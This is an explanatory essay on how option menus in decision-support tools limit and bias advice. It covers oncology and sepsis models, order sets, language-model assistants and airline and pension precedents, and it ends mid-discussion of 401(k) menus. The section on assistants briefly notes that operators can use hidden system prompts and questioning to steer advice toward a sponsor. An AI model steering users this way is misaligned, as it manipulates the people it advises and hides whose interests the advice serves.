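# Who Sets the Option Menu for AI Decision Support, and How It Biases Advice

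## What an option menu is and how it limits advice

Decision support is software that informs or recommends a choice that a person then makes. Doctors use it to pick treatments, travel agents to find flights, and savers to divide a pension among funds. In each case, somebody has already decided what the software can suggest. That set of possible suggestions is the option menu, and the advice can be no better than the best option on it.

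Watson for Oncology, a cancer adviser that IBM developed with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, had this limit. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the software sorted treatments into recommended, for consideration, and not recommended. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, ran the records of 165 patients with advanced lung cancer through it and compared the output with what doctors at their Beijing hospital had prescribed. The two agreed in 121 cases (73.3%). In 28 of the 44 disagreements, the doctors had used icotinib (18 patients) or nedaplatin (10), which Chinese regulators had approved but US regulators had not, and Watson could not suggest either drug. Counting each drug as a match for its nearest equivalent on Watson's list raises agreement to 90.3%.

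The two gaps were not equally costly. Yao and colleagues describe icotinib as about as effective as similar drugs that Watson did list, so a patient who got one of those instead would lose little. Nedaplatin is another matter. They cite research in which it was less toxic than its older relative cisplatin and patients lived longer on it, especially those with squamous tumours. If that is right, advice to give such a patient cisplatin was sound among the drugs on Watson's list and poor among the drugs in the hospital's pharmacy. Better reasoning inside Watson would not have helped, because the better drug was missing from the list. (The researchers were comparing Watson with their own department's prescriptions, and they measured agreement, not how the patients fared.)

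### The terms

In medicine this software is called clinical decision support, or CDS. *Clinical Decision Support*, a guide from ONC, the US government's health-technology office, includes alerts, reminders, guidelines, diagnostic aids and order sets, which are prepared lists of tests and treatments that a clinician can order together for one condition. These tools all have an option menu, whether they follow rules that people wrote or are what ONC calls "predictive", meaning that they derive relationships from training data and use them to produce a prediction, a classification or a recommendation.

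Machine-learning researchers call the menu an action space, meaning every action a model can output. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tests a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its action space is a grid of twelve treatment plans, with fluid treatment along one side and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) along the other. The model looks up similar past patients to estimate the patient's risk of dying under each plan, then recommends the plan with the lowest risk. The grid doesn't include a change of antibiotic, so the model can never recommend one, whatever the patient's records contain.

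The menu setter is the person or body that decides whether an option is on the menu and whether it is the default. A menu may have several setters. For example, US drug approvals limited Watson's menu, and the New York specialists made their choices within those limits. A default is the option that takes effect, or is already filled in, unless the user changes it, such as "30 tablets" in the quantity box of a new prescription form.

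A trigger is the rule that decides when, and for which patients, a system gives advice. In *Beyond the threshold*, Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2013) describe an everyday example, a rule that checks the patient's low-density lipoprotein, the "bad" cholesterol, at each office visit. A high reading sets off an alert to prescribe a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The doctor can then order the statin, defer the alert, schedule another test or add a diagnosis to the record. The visit and the high reading make up the trigger, and the responses offered are the menu. If the menu had only those four responses, it would have no button for referring the patient to a dietitian. The doctor could still make the referral, but would have to think of it unprompted.

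A chatbot's menu is harder to see because nobody has written it down as a list. *Choice via AI* (2026), a paper in economic theory, models an AI adviser as a function that returns a recommendation for each menu the user has in mind, but that may use a different menu from the user's. In its example, a user asks for something from the economics literature and gets a paper from the *Annual Review of Political Science*, because the software's definition of "economics" is broader than the user's. The user cannot see that definition. A menu can therefore contain too many options as well as too few. Watson ranked immunotherapy drugs first for many of the Beijing patients, although China had not yet approved those drugs when the patients needed treatment. That is largely why only five of the 165 had received anything from Watson's top group.

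### Menu loss

Let *A* be the set of all options that exist for a case and *M* the part of *A* on the menu. Let *u(a)* be the value of option *a* to the user, on any scale where more is better. An adviser that ranks flawlessly but can pick only from *M* still costs the user the menu loss:

menu loss = (highest *u* in *A*) − (highest *u* in *M*)

In an invented example, four treatments for chronic low back pain have these values: exercise therapy 0.80, an anti-inflammatory drug 0.75, a short-acting opioid 0.60, and a long-acting opioid 0.50. With all four on the menu, the loss is zero. If the menu holds only the two opioids, a flawless adviser recommends the short-acting one, and the user gets 0.60 where 0.80 was possible, a loss of 0.20. Adding the anti-inflammatory cuts the loss to 0.05. Adding a third opioid worth 0.55 does not change the loss, so the length of a menu is a poor guide to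 how much the user loses.

The numbers are made up, as is the ranking of short-acting opioids above long-acting ones, but the broad order has support. *WHO releases lower back pain guideline* (Attwooll, 2024) reports that the World Health Organization assessed 37 interventions for chronic low back pain, conditionally recommended structured exercise, allowed anti-inflammatories and advised against opioids. A 2026 review in the medical journal *JAMA* reached similar conclusions. According to RheumNow's *JAMA Review on Low Back Pain* (2026), it placed exercise and cognitive behavioural therapy (a talking treatment) first on the evidence, called anti-inflammatories the only first-line drugs, and found that opioids offer minimal benefit at significant risk.

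When an adviser recommends option *r*, the user's total shortfall is the menu loss plus the ranking loss, which is the gap between the best option on the menu and *r*. If the two-opioid system recommends the long-acting drug, the total shortfall is 0.30, with 0.20 from the menu and 0.10 from bad ranking. A developer who tests the system only against the options it can output will find and fix the ranking loss, then report a perfect score even though the menu loss of 0.20 remains.

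Filling in *A* and *u* for a real case takes judgement. Someone with a stomach ulcer will not get 0.75 from an anti-inflammatory, so the loss differs from patient to patient. An option also does not belong in *A* merely because it exists somewhere. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) compared Watson with a Korean hospital's specialists on 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer. Three of those patients turned down a drug that Watson recommended, because the national insurance did not cover it.

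### Five ways to shape advice

A menu setter can leave an option out. Of the five methods, this is the only one that the menu-loss formula captures directly. Choi and colleagues found an example in Korea, where doctors routinely use a drug combination called S-1. For some patients with recurrent cancer, the hospital's team chose an S-1 regimen that was "unknown to WFO".

Setting a default does not remove any options. If the back-pain form opens with the long-acting opioid already selected, the clinician can still choose exercise with one click, so the menu loss is zero. But a clinician who accepts the form as it stands delivers 0.50, and researchers have repeatedly found that people tend to keep defaults.

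The order of options affects which ones get attention, as when a screen lists opioids at the top and exercise at the bottom. Ordering becomes omission when the screen shows only the top few options. One display in the sepsis experiment showed only the two or three plans with the lowest predicted risk and left out the other nine or ten.

What triggers an option menu affects how many decisions its advice reaches. An alert that opens whenever a patient reports pain suggests painkillers to far more doctors than one that opens only after exercise has failed, even if both list the same options. An auditor who checks only the options will miss this difference.

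Choosing the goal by which options are scored is the hardest of the five to spot, because the menu can be complete and the options correctly ranked by that goal. If the back-pain options are scored by relief within the first hour, exercise drops to the bottom. The sepsis model scores plans by deaths in hospital, so sparing the kidneys without changing the death rate does not improve a plan's score. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that such stand-in measures shape the options before anyone makes a decision. Once a system represents need as predicted cost, some courses of action look realistic and others hardly appear, so the resulting set of options is not "a neutral menu". The paper's argument is philosophical, and it does not measure the effect.

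### Why a restricted menu is not proof of bias

People have option menus, just as AI systems do. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, studied important personal decisions and found that people identify fewer than half of their alternatives, and that the ones they overlook are on average as good as the ones they think of. Even if a system's menu has gaps, it may still include more options than its user would have listed alone.

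Narrowing the menu can also improve decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about containing a wildfire. At each turn the software scored every possible move and greyed out those that fell too far below the best. Players had to choose among the rest and could not override the restriction. One setting controlled the cut-off, which could range from allowing every move to allowing only the highest-scoring one. Players with the narrowed choice scored about 30% better than players on their own, and over 2% better than the software playing alone. The restriction was benign because the researchers chose the cut-off to raise the players' own scores.

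Economists study the same problem under the name "delegation", where someone must rely on a better-informed adviser with different interests and can only decide which options to permit. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) traces the idea to Bengt Holmström's 1978 work and mentions investors who depend on financial advisers whose contracts don't tie their pay to the investors' returns. Holmström showed that the adviser should get more freedom the closer their preferences are to those of the person they advise. In *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024), the adviser sees the true value of each option but adds a private bias to it before choosing.

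If all four back-pain options are on the menu and the adviser privately gains 0.35 from each long-acting opioid prescription, the adviser rates that drug at 0.85, above exercise at 0.80, and the patient ends up with 0.50. If the drug is removed from the menu, the same adviser recommends exercise and the patient is 0.30 better off. Khodabakhsh and colleagues give the example of a health service whose doctors earn a share of the cost of treatment, and which caps the price of the treatments they may choose. They prove that a simple cut-off of this kind secures at least a third of what the best possible menu would, provided that the options' values vary independently and that any alternative the adviser can always fall back on has a fixed value. The proof also assumes that the menu setter knows the size of each bias and wants what is best for the user, whereas a drug's seller with the same power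 over the menu could remove exercise instead.

### Three claims to test one by one

People who complain about an option menu usually claim that it limits the advice, that it reflects the interests of whoever set it, and that it changes what people decide. Each claim can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

Software that picks from a fixed list can't recommend an option missing from it, but how much is lost as a result is uncertain. The rate at which experts disagree with the software is at best a rough measure of that loss, because disagreements can have other causes. In *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations*, Liu and colleagues (2018) found that Watson and the doctors disagreed in 51 of 149 Chinese lung-cancer cases. Only 7 of the disagreements arose because the doctors used local drugs in place of Watson's. In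 34, the doctors had given chemotherapy and radiotherapy one after the other, while Watson advised giving them together. The researchers' explanation is that many Chinese patients cannot tolerate both at once.

Showing that a menu reflects its setter's interests requires knowing who made the decision, what they stood to gain, and whether the menu would have been different without that gain. The evidence on Watson's gaps does not show this. Yao and colleagues attribute the missing drugs to US approvals, Choi and colleagues attribute most disagreements to differences between American and Korean practice, and neither team reports that anyone profited. Practice Fusion is a different kind of case, because the health-records company took money from an opioid maker for an alert about pain.

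In the sepsis experiment, a menu changed which plans physicians chose but hardly changed how often they chose an optimal one. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 US critical-care physicians up to six difficult cases each and withheld the model's advice in one of them. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice beforehand. When the screen listed "options to consider", physicians chose a listed plan 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% without the advice. The study did not detect a weaker effect when the listed plans were poor. The share of decisions that the experts rated optimal was 47.9% with the list and 47.1% without it.

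Other physicians in the experiment saw a single recommended plan, and many used it as a starting point. When the recommended plan was poor, they often chose a plan one step away on the grid, and those neighbouring plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away. If these physicians had always followed the recommendation, 31.8% of their decisions would have been optimal. The actual figure was 56.3%, which was not significantly better than that of physicians with no advice.

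## Where the menu is fixed inside a decision-support system

In the sepsis experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues let physicians choose among 14 to 16 plans per case, while the model that advised them had only twelve. The additional plans were conditional, such as giving less than a litre of fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient doesn't respond. The model could never recommend these plans because its grid didn't include conditional options.

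Other systems drop options at other points. Whoever writes an alert chooses most of the options on its menu in advance, while a chatbot's menu also depends on what its software looks up after the user asks a question. Someone decides on each of these exclusions, and most are recorded, but users can seldom see the records.

### Alerts and order sets

A hospital committee or the software's vendor usually chooses the guideline behind an alert or order set. An alert that suggests a statin when cholesterol is high fits a guideline with a cholesterol threshold. A guideline based on the overall risk of heart disease would also count smoking, age and blood pressure, and would pick out different patients. An option missing from the chosen guideline will probably be missing from the alert too, even if the guideline panel left it out because of a conflict of interest.

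An analyst then turns the guideline's words into a trigger, using data that the record system already holds, so a patient who has never had a cholesterol test can't set off the statin alert. The alert log lists only the occasions when the alert appeared, so an auditor won't find that patient there. The auditor has to apply the guideline's own criteria to the full list of patients and see whom the trigger missed.

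The on-screen wording can remove options that the guideline kept. "High cholesterol: prescribe a statin" and "High cholesterol: discuss treatment" could be based on the same guideline, but only the second allows for a change of diet. If the hospital has saved copies of earlier screens, they are the best evidence of such wording choices.

The final step in narrowing the options in an order set is choosing which orders to list, which to tick in advance and at what dose. A single doctor may make these choices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, describes order sets tailored to a condition, a disease or "clinician preference", so two doctors on one ward may see different menus for the same illness. Comparing the current presets in the order-set file with the orders doctors placed shows how often doctors changed the presets.

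The guidance also recommends that the software or its labelling name the intended patients, list the inputs, and explain in plain language how the developer arrived at the recommendations, for example through an expert panel or a statistical model. This guidance is not binding and is meant for developers who want their software to stay outside device regulation. A buyer can still ask for each item, along with the committee's minutes, which are the most likely place to find rejected options.

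### Predictive scores

A risk score produces a number and may not mention any treatment. Its menu comes from decisions about which outcome it predicts and what happens when the score is high.

The developer chooses which outcome the model predicts, often from whatever the available records contain. Healthcare costs are easy to find in billing data, so a developer might use them as a stand-in for medical need. But people who have trouble getting care cost less than equally sick people who get it easily, so they receive lower scores and fewer offers of help. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that cost-based measures in widely used risk scores have encoded racial disparities in this way. The patients who miss out may never learn that a programme existed. The model's documentation should name the predicted outcome, and an auditor can check it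 against the data column used for training.

The time span of the prediction also matters, partly for legal reasons. FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements on software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the requirements apply. This gives developers who want to avoid the requirements a reason to predict over a longer period, whether or not that is more useful to the doctor.

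The hospital or vendor then attaches an action to the score. One of the guidance's examples is software that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into a single recommended pathway, such as conservative management or referral to a surgical spine specialist. If those are the only two pathways, every patient gets one or the other. Suppose the score predicts who will have surgery within a year. A patient could score high because local surgeons operate readily, and the software would then recommend referral to a surgeon. Even if the prediction were accurate, it would not show whether surgery helps this patient more than exercise.

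The cut-off and its linked action are usually stored in the hospital's own settings, where staff can change them without changing the model. An evaluation of the score's accuracy therefore won't cover them.

### Treatment models and the AI Clinician

In reinforcement learning, a model learns which action to take in each situation from the rewards that followed past actions. It can't safely experiment on patients, so researchers usually train it on records of what doctors did. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known example in sepsis, the AI Clinician. The researchers developed it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, sorted patients' conditions into 750 states, and scored survival to 90 days as +100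 and death as −100. The model then chose the treatment with the highest expected score for each state.

The researchers narrowed the menu in several steps before that search began. They counted rapid control of the infection and support for failing organs among the principles of sepsis care, but kept only intravenous fluids and vasopressors as actions. They selected patients with a suspected infection, which they identified by an antibiotic prescription together with a laboratory culture. So every patient in the data had an antibiotic prescription, but the model could not recommend starting, stopping or changing one.

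They also combined salt solutions, other fluids and blood products into one total volume, and converted doses of five vasopressors to equivalent doses of one of them, norepinephrine. The model could therefore suggest more or less vasopressor, but not which one to use.

Finally, they split each treatment into "none" and four dose ranges, each holding a quarter of the non-zero doses. Combining five fluid levels with five vasopressor levels gave 25 actions. The top fluid level covered everything above 530 millilitres in four hours. *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics with Factored Action Spaces* (2025) reproduces a similar grid, in which the top range runs from about half a litre to almost ten litres, so the model treats very different doses as one action.

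### Why the grid is so small

Komorowski and colleagues explain that including the other treatments would have required a much larger dataset. The training data covered 13,666 admissions. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), their reply to critics, puts the average stay at 14.42 steps. A rough calculation from these figures gives about 197,000 treatment decisions spread over 18,750 combinations (750 states × 25 actions), or between ten and eleven decisions per combination. Adding a choice of five antibiotics would multiply the combinations by five and leave about two decisions for each. Doctors also favour some treatments heavily, so many combinations would have no data.

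Scores based on only a few patients are unreliable. Suppose that 200 very sick patients got the usual treatment and 80 survived, for an average score of −20. Four others got an unusual treatment and three survived, for an average of +50. The model would prefer the unusual treatment, although its score would have been zero if one more of those four patients had died. This problem is central to an objection that Jeter and colleagues raised in 2019. As *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises it, the most common treatments for severely ill patients have consistently low rewards, while rarer ones may have high but noisy estimates, so the model may learn to recommend something dangerous to the patients most at risk.

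The AI Clinician's builders had anticipated some of this. They excluded any transition (a move from one state to another under a given treatment) that occurred fewer than five times, which shortened the menu again in some states. In their reply, they said that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237, nearly a third, 5% or fewer had received it. In a state of average size, 5% is about 13 decisions, which is little evidence for a life-and-death recommendation.

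Removing rare actions therefore makes a model safer but leaves it fewer options. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, faced this choice on a larger scale with a model for mechanical ventilators. Six settings, divided into ranges that clinicians defined, gave 26,880 possible combinations. The researchers kept only the 1,870 that appeared in their data, about 7%. They argue that clinicians avoid the missing combinations for good reason. For example, setting both the size of each breath and the oxygen level too low could deprive the organs of oxygen. That argument is sound for obviously dangerous settings, but this filter also removes any good combination that nobody in those hospitals had tried.

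The same researchers built versions that choose exact numbers, rather than dose ranges, for settings such as pressure and breathing rate. One reason was that a range has to be converted to a number before anyone can use it, and their experiments showed that this conversion can push a model into regions where its predictions are highly uncertain.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In a separate test on 79,073 admissions from 128 hospitals, the AI Clinician's strategy had an estimated value of 84.5 on the −100 to +100 scale, against 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. It would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors. No patient was treated on its advice, so the researchers estimated its value from past cases, giving more weight to those in which the doctor did what the model would have done.

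Jeter and colleagues applied this kind of estimate to a strategy of never giving either treatment, and in most of their runs it scored higher than the doctors' treatment. The reply was that such an estimate draws only on patients who received no treatment, who are the healthiest, and that the same effect can't explain the AI Clinician's score because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. The second point rules out the crudest form of the error. But the first confirms that a strategy's score depends on which patients happened to be treated as it recommends, so the gap between 84.5 and 56.9 is weak evidence that patients would live longer.

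Komorowski and colleagues, who built the system, had a better case on other points. Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so their results could not show whether the original was reproducible. Jeter and colleagues also wanted more attention to short-term blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that trials had found no difference in deaths between blood-pressure targets, and kept survival as the goal. They conceded that four-hour steps are "quite coarse". With steps that long, the model could not recommend a change after ten minutes. They also wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

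In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) point out that pivotal moments in sepsis care occur in the emergency department, and question whether the data collected there are adequate for a reinforcement learning model.

### How recent models define their actions

The grid of fluid and vasopressor doses goes back at least to *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), which limited the actions to these two treatments because both are very important in sepsis and doctors disagree about when to give them and how much. That is a reasonable basis for a research question, but later researchers then reused the same menu. *medR* (2026) and *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) both work on better ways to define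 the reward, and both keep 25 combinations of the two treatments. *Q-function Decomposition* enlarges the grid to as many as 14 × 14, or 196 actions, which gives finer doses but no new treatment. In these cases, a reader can trace who set the menu through a citation to earlier work.

Sivaraman and colleagues have only twelve treatment plans, but these cover a wider range of treatment. Their fluid choices include diuretics, drugs that make the body shed water, so the model can recommend removing fluid from an overloaded patient, which the 25-action grid can't. Their vasopressor choices are only none, one, or more than one. Even with fewer plans, data are scarce, because each recommendation rests on 100 similar past cases, or about eight per plan if they divide evenly. In a test on 6,928 patients, the model's recommendations had an estimated value 2.97 points higher than the doctors' decisions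 overall. For patients whose plausible plans differed widely, the estimate was 1.43 points below the doctors'. That shortfall could be chance, but the drop compared with other patients was statistically significant.

Another approach is to ask a single question. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals to learn when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already on norepinephrine. This restores a choice that the AI Clinician's pooling had removed. The model recommended starting vasopressin more often than doctors had. *ABC's of AI*, an appraisal written for clinicians, urges caution because the apparent survival benefit is larger than trials of such drugs led doctors to expect. Together, those trials estimated a 5% lower risk of death, with a margin of error that includes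 no benefit.

Other researchers have built separate tools for antibiotics and steroids in sepsis. A hospital could install all of them and still have no system that compares changing the antibiotic with giving more fluid, because each tool ranks only its own options.

A developer can also discourage an option by giving it a large penalty in the reward. Zhao warns against relying on penalties alone for treatments that must never be given, since a model can still recommend one when a gain elsewhere outweighs the penalty. Someone checking a treatment model therefore needs both its list of actions and its reward formula. Zhao also recommends recording who chose the goal and whose outcomes it counts. This menu is the easiest to inspect for published models because the methods section usually gives the actions and the reward.

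### Language-model assistants

Some assistants have a strict menu, even though a language model can name almost any treatment. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) builds a sepsis adviser from a language model, and the adviser must recommend one of the 25 fluid and vasopressor combinations. A general assistant has no such list, but its operator's choices make some options likely and others rare.

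The operator first chooses which sources to license. If it pays for a drug reference but not a physiotherapy library, the assistant gives more information about drugs. Contracts and lists of sources record this choice. During retrieval, software then searches those sources and passes a few documents to the model. Documents that rank too low don't reach it. Qiu and Mei (2026) observe in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* that outside auditors usually have no access to the search index or the ranking scores.

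The operator may use the system prompt to tell the model to prefer certain treatments or avoid certain subjects, and the user normally can't see that prompt. Connected tools can restrict the options more. In Qiu and Mei's example, a travel assistant that searches Expedia and not Booking.com excludes whatever only Booking.com sells. Filters inside the chosen tool remove more options. A log of tool calls would show which tool the assistant used and with what settings.

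Because each stage works on what the previous one passed along, small chances multiply. Qiu and Mei express this as a sum over the tools that an assistant might choose. In simplified form:

chance that an option appears = sum over tools of (chance of choosing the tool × chance that it returns the option × chance that the answer mentions it)

Suppose that someone asks about chronic back pain, and the assistant picks a drug database 90% of the time and a guideline search 10% of the time. The database never returns exercise therapy. The guideline search returns it 80% of the time, and the answer then mentions it 75% of the time. Exercise appears in 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 6% of answers. If the assistant chose the two tools equally often, the figure would be 30%, with no change to the model's medical knowledge. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that the assistant mentions only what its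 tools return. A model may also recall exercise from its training.)

This is why free text doesn't remove the menu. The assistant could mention exercise in any answer, but 94 of 100 users would not read about it. Whether an option is on an assistant's menu is therefore a matter of degree. It depends on how often the option appears in answers, which a single test question can't measure.

The questions an assistant asks also affect its advice. If it never asks which treatments a patient has already tried, it may recommend one that failed. The transcript records the questions asked, but a reader has to work out which ones were missing. Operators can use both prompts and questions to favour a sponsor, and researchers have tested this in experiments. Finally, the answer format limits which options the user sees. An assistant told to give three short suggestions will leave out the fourth, however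 good it is.

### One patient, four systems

A hypothetical patient shows how the cuts differ. A 70-year-old woman with heart failure arrives at hospital with sepsis. A scan shows a stone blocking one kidney, with infected urine trapped behind it. Her kidney needs draining urgently. Her doctors should also consider changing the antibiotic when the laboratory identifies the bacteria, giving a little fluid with a vasopressor in reserve, and adding vasopressin if norepinephrine isn't enough.

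The sepsis order set starts with an antibiotic and a preset volume of fluid. *Artificial intelligence in health care* gives the traditional minimum as 30 millilitres per kilogram, which is 2.1 litres for a 70-kilogram woman. The preset dose excludes the cautious fluid plan unless a doctor edits the dose. The order set omits drainage because the committee listed only orders that nearly every patient with sepsis needs.

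Her risk score then passes the hospital's cut-off, and the ward gets a message to call the intensive-care team. The score correctly predicts that she may die. But the hospital has attached the same action to every high score, whatever the cause, so the message doesn't suggest calling a urologist.

In intensive care, a model with the AI Clinician's 25 actions recommends a fluid volume and a vasopressor dose. It cannot recommend changing the antibiotic, because the builders included only those two treatments. It also cannot recommend vasopressin specifically, because they pooled the vasopressors, or a conditional plan, because they made each action a fixed pair of doses.

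A doctor now asks a language-model assistant what to do about blood pressure that stays low on norepinephrine. The assistant retrieves a chapter on drugs for shock and suggests vasopressin, which is back on the menu, and two other drug treatments. The chapter also mentions reviewing the antibiotic, but that comes fourth and the format allows only three suggestions, so the assistant leaves it out. The assistant doesn't ask about scans, and the doctor doesn't mention the stone.

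| System | Where drainage drops out | Who made the cut | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order set | Choice of preset orders | Hospital committee | Order-set file and minutes |
| Risk score | Action attached to a high score | Hospital managers | Alert settings |
| Treatment model | Choice of two treatments | Model's developers | Methods section or action list |
| Assistant | Retrieval and questions to the user | Assistant's operator | Search log, system prompt and transcript |

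None of the four systems evaluated draining the kidney, so none suggests it. A doctor might mistake its absence for four recommendations against it.

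## How to trace who set the menu and what they gain

The committee that left kidney drainage off the sepsis order set had an innocent reason, since few patients with sepsis need it. Another committee might leave it off because the hospital has no urologist at night, and a third because a drug company helped write the order set. The order set would look the same in all three hospitals. To tell the reasons apart, an auditor must find out who pays the menu setters and what each option is worth to them.

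### Recording each decision

The auditor starts with the stages where options drop out, such as the choice of guideline, the trigger and the preset orders. For each stage, the auditor records the decision, who made it, who pays them, what they gain from each option, and who could overrule them.

The record should name the person or committee who made the decision and give the date, because nobody can question "the system" about its reasons. Sometimes a hospital installs a vendor's template and never reviews it. The record should then name both, because the vendor made the decision and the hospital let it stand.

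Payment includes salaries, fees, grants and shares in a company, whether they go to the menu setter or to the setter's employer. These gains matter to the extent that they differ between options. A vendor that charges a flat annual fee earns the same whether the doctor orders exercise or surgery. If a clinic also pays that vendor $40 for each patient the software refers, the vendor earns $40 more from that referral than from any other option on the menu. At 2,000 referrals a year, the vendor earns an extra $80,000.

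A person who could overrule the decision is a real check only if they know about it and have no stake in it. It helps to ask when they last changed something.

Here is the completed record for an invented hospital's tool for chronic low back pain:

| Stage | Decision | Who decided | Who pays them | What they gain | Who could overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | List surgery, omit talking therapy | Spine surgeons' society | Members and device makers | More operations and standing for the specialty | Hospital's CDS committee |
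| Trigger | Open the tool only at the third visit | Clinic's lead doctor | Hospital | Fewer interruptions | CDS committee |
| Drug list | Offer one cheap anti-inflammatory | Pharmacy committee | Hospital | Lower drug costs | Medical director |
| Preset orders | Tick a spine scan in advance | Risk manager | Hospital | Less risk of a lawsuit over a missed tumour; income from scans | Medical director |
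| Options shown | Remove the exercise class | Physiotherapy manager | Hospital | A shorter waiting list | Medical director |
| Screen order | Put an online spine clinic first | Software vendor | Hospital and the clinic | $40 per referral | Hospital, if its contract allows edits |

A search for sales commissions would identify only the interest in the last row. The pharmacy committee wants to control costs, the risk manager fears a lawsuit, and two managers want to limit their staff's workload. Loyalty to a specialty is harder to document. A surgeon who has seen many operations go well may sincerely recommend surgery without earning anything from it. The guideline panel's membership list is better evidence of that loyalty than its payment records, although guideline authors may also have received payments.

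Acting on any of these motives can also help patients. Money saved on drugs can pay for other care, and a tool that opens less often may get more attention when it does. So the record alone can't establish bias. The best further evidence is a comparison with a similar menu set by someone with no such stake. Hospitals can rarely supply such a comparison, but researchers and officials have come closer to one with airline bookings, pensions and automated investment advice.

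### Airlines that owned the booking screen

In the mid-1970s, US airlines discussed building a shared reservation system for travel agents. *Estimating the Effects of Display Bias in Computer Reservation Systems* (1990), which came out of work on an antitrust suit by Continental Airlines, recounts how United withdrew to build its own system, Apollo, and American withdrew to build Sabre. By 1985, travel agencies using Sabre had 43% of the industry's revenue and those using Apollo had 27%, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985). Both systems also listed rivals' flights, because no airline flew everywhere and few agents had a second system.

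The owners gained from the order of the list. In the court's hypothetical example, a customer asks an agent for a flight from Denver to New York at around noon. Frontier has one that leaves at noon, and United has one that leaves at 12:25. If Apollo adds a 30-minute penalty to rivals' flights before sorting them, it treats Frontier's as a 12:30 departure and puts United's first. The true times still appear, so an alert agent can see which flight is closer to noon. But each screen held only eight flights, and penalties could push a convenient flight onto the next screen, which the agent saw only after pressing a button.

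How much the owners gained is uncertain. GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), a review by the US Congress's audit office, compared the rival estimates. A 1983 analysis for United concluded that an agency's use of Apollo, rather than another airline's system, raised United's revenue by 13%. United later argued that this included bookings it had merely avoided losing to a competitor's system, and that the true increase was roughly half as large. Consultants for 11 other airlines put the profit from extra bookings at more than $500 million per system between 1978 and 1990. United estimated its profit at about $42 million up to 1984.

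GAO concluded that the data were too poor to settle the matter and found that the consultants had counted some revenue twice. All the estimates came from companies with a stake in the answer. They also included effects other than screen order. Agents may have favoured the airline whose equipment they used, and the system owned by an airline had better information about that airline's last few seats. There is good evidence that ownership brought in extra bookings, but it doesn't show how many came from the display.

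The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the airlines, banned biased displays from November 1984 and required owners to charge all airlines the same fees. United challenged the rules in the Seventh Circuit and lost. Owners could still gain in other ways. The owners of Apollo and Sabre set their uniform fees so high that some airlines' charges more than tripled. A notice in the Federal Register (1997), the US government's journal of regulations, refers to a dispute about a later change to how Apollo displayed single-plane flights. The change allegedly benefited United.

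*Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) opens with the example of airline reservation systems. It defines bias as systematic and unfair discrimination against some people or groups in favour of others, and traces it to three origins: attitudes that predate the software, technical choices and limits, and changes in how or where people use it. One rule it examines ranked connections on a single airline above connections between two. This put foreign airlines at a disadvantage. They generally couldn't carry passengers between US cities, so a trip from an inland city to London on a foreign airline usually needed a second carrier and ranked lower. An auditor who only read the rule could miss this, because many passengers prefer to stay with one airline and the rule looks reasonable. An auditor can detect the bias by running the rule on real routes and counting whose flights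 move up.

The Department of Transportation repealed the rules (Federal Register, 2004) but kept its authority to act against anti-competitive practices. By then the airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, and travellers could book on the internet. In comments before the repeal, the Department of Justice advised against regulating the systems' prices for the time being, but it assumed the airlines had given up ownership permanently and wanted any return to face close scrutiny. Separating ownership of a system from the sellers it lists removes one reason to bias the display, though an independent owner could still sell the top position.

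### Fund companies that set pension menus

A 401(k) is a US workplace pension in which employees divide their savings among the funds on a menu. The employer is legally responsible for the plan, but usually hires another company to run it and help set the menu. That company often sells investment funds too, so it has a reason to list its own.

In *It Pays to Set the Menu*, Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu (2015) tested whether companies gain from setting the fund menus of 401(k) plans. They collected the menus of 2,494 plans from 1998 to 2009 and identified each plan's trustee, the company that holds its assets. In about 76% of the plans, the trustee belonged to a fund company. Most menus mixed the trustee's own funds with outside ones, and many funds appeared as the trustee's own on one menu and as an outside fund on another. They could therefore compare how different trustees treated the same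 fund at the same time, so differences between funds can't explain differences in treatment.

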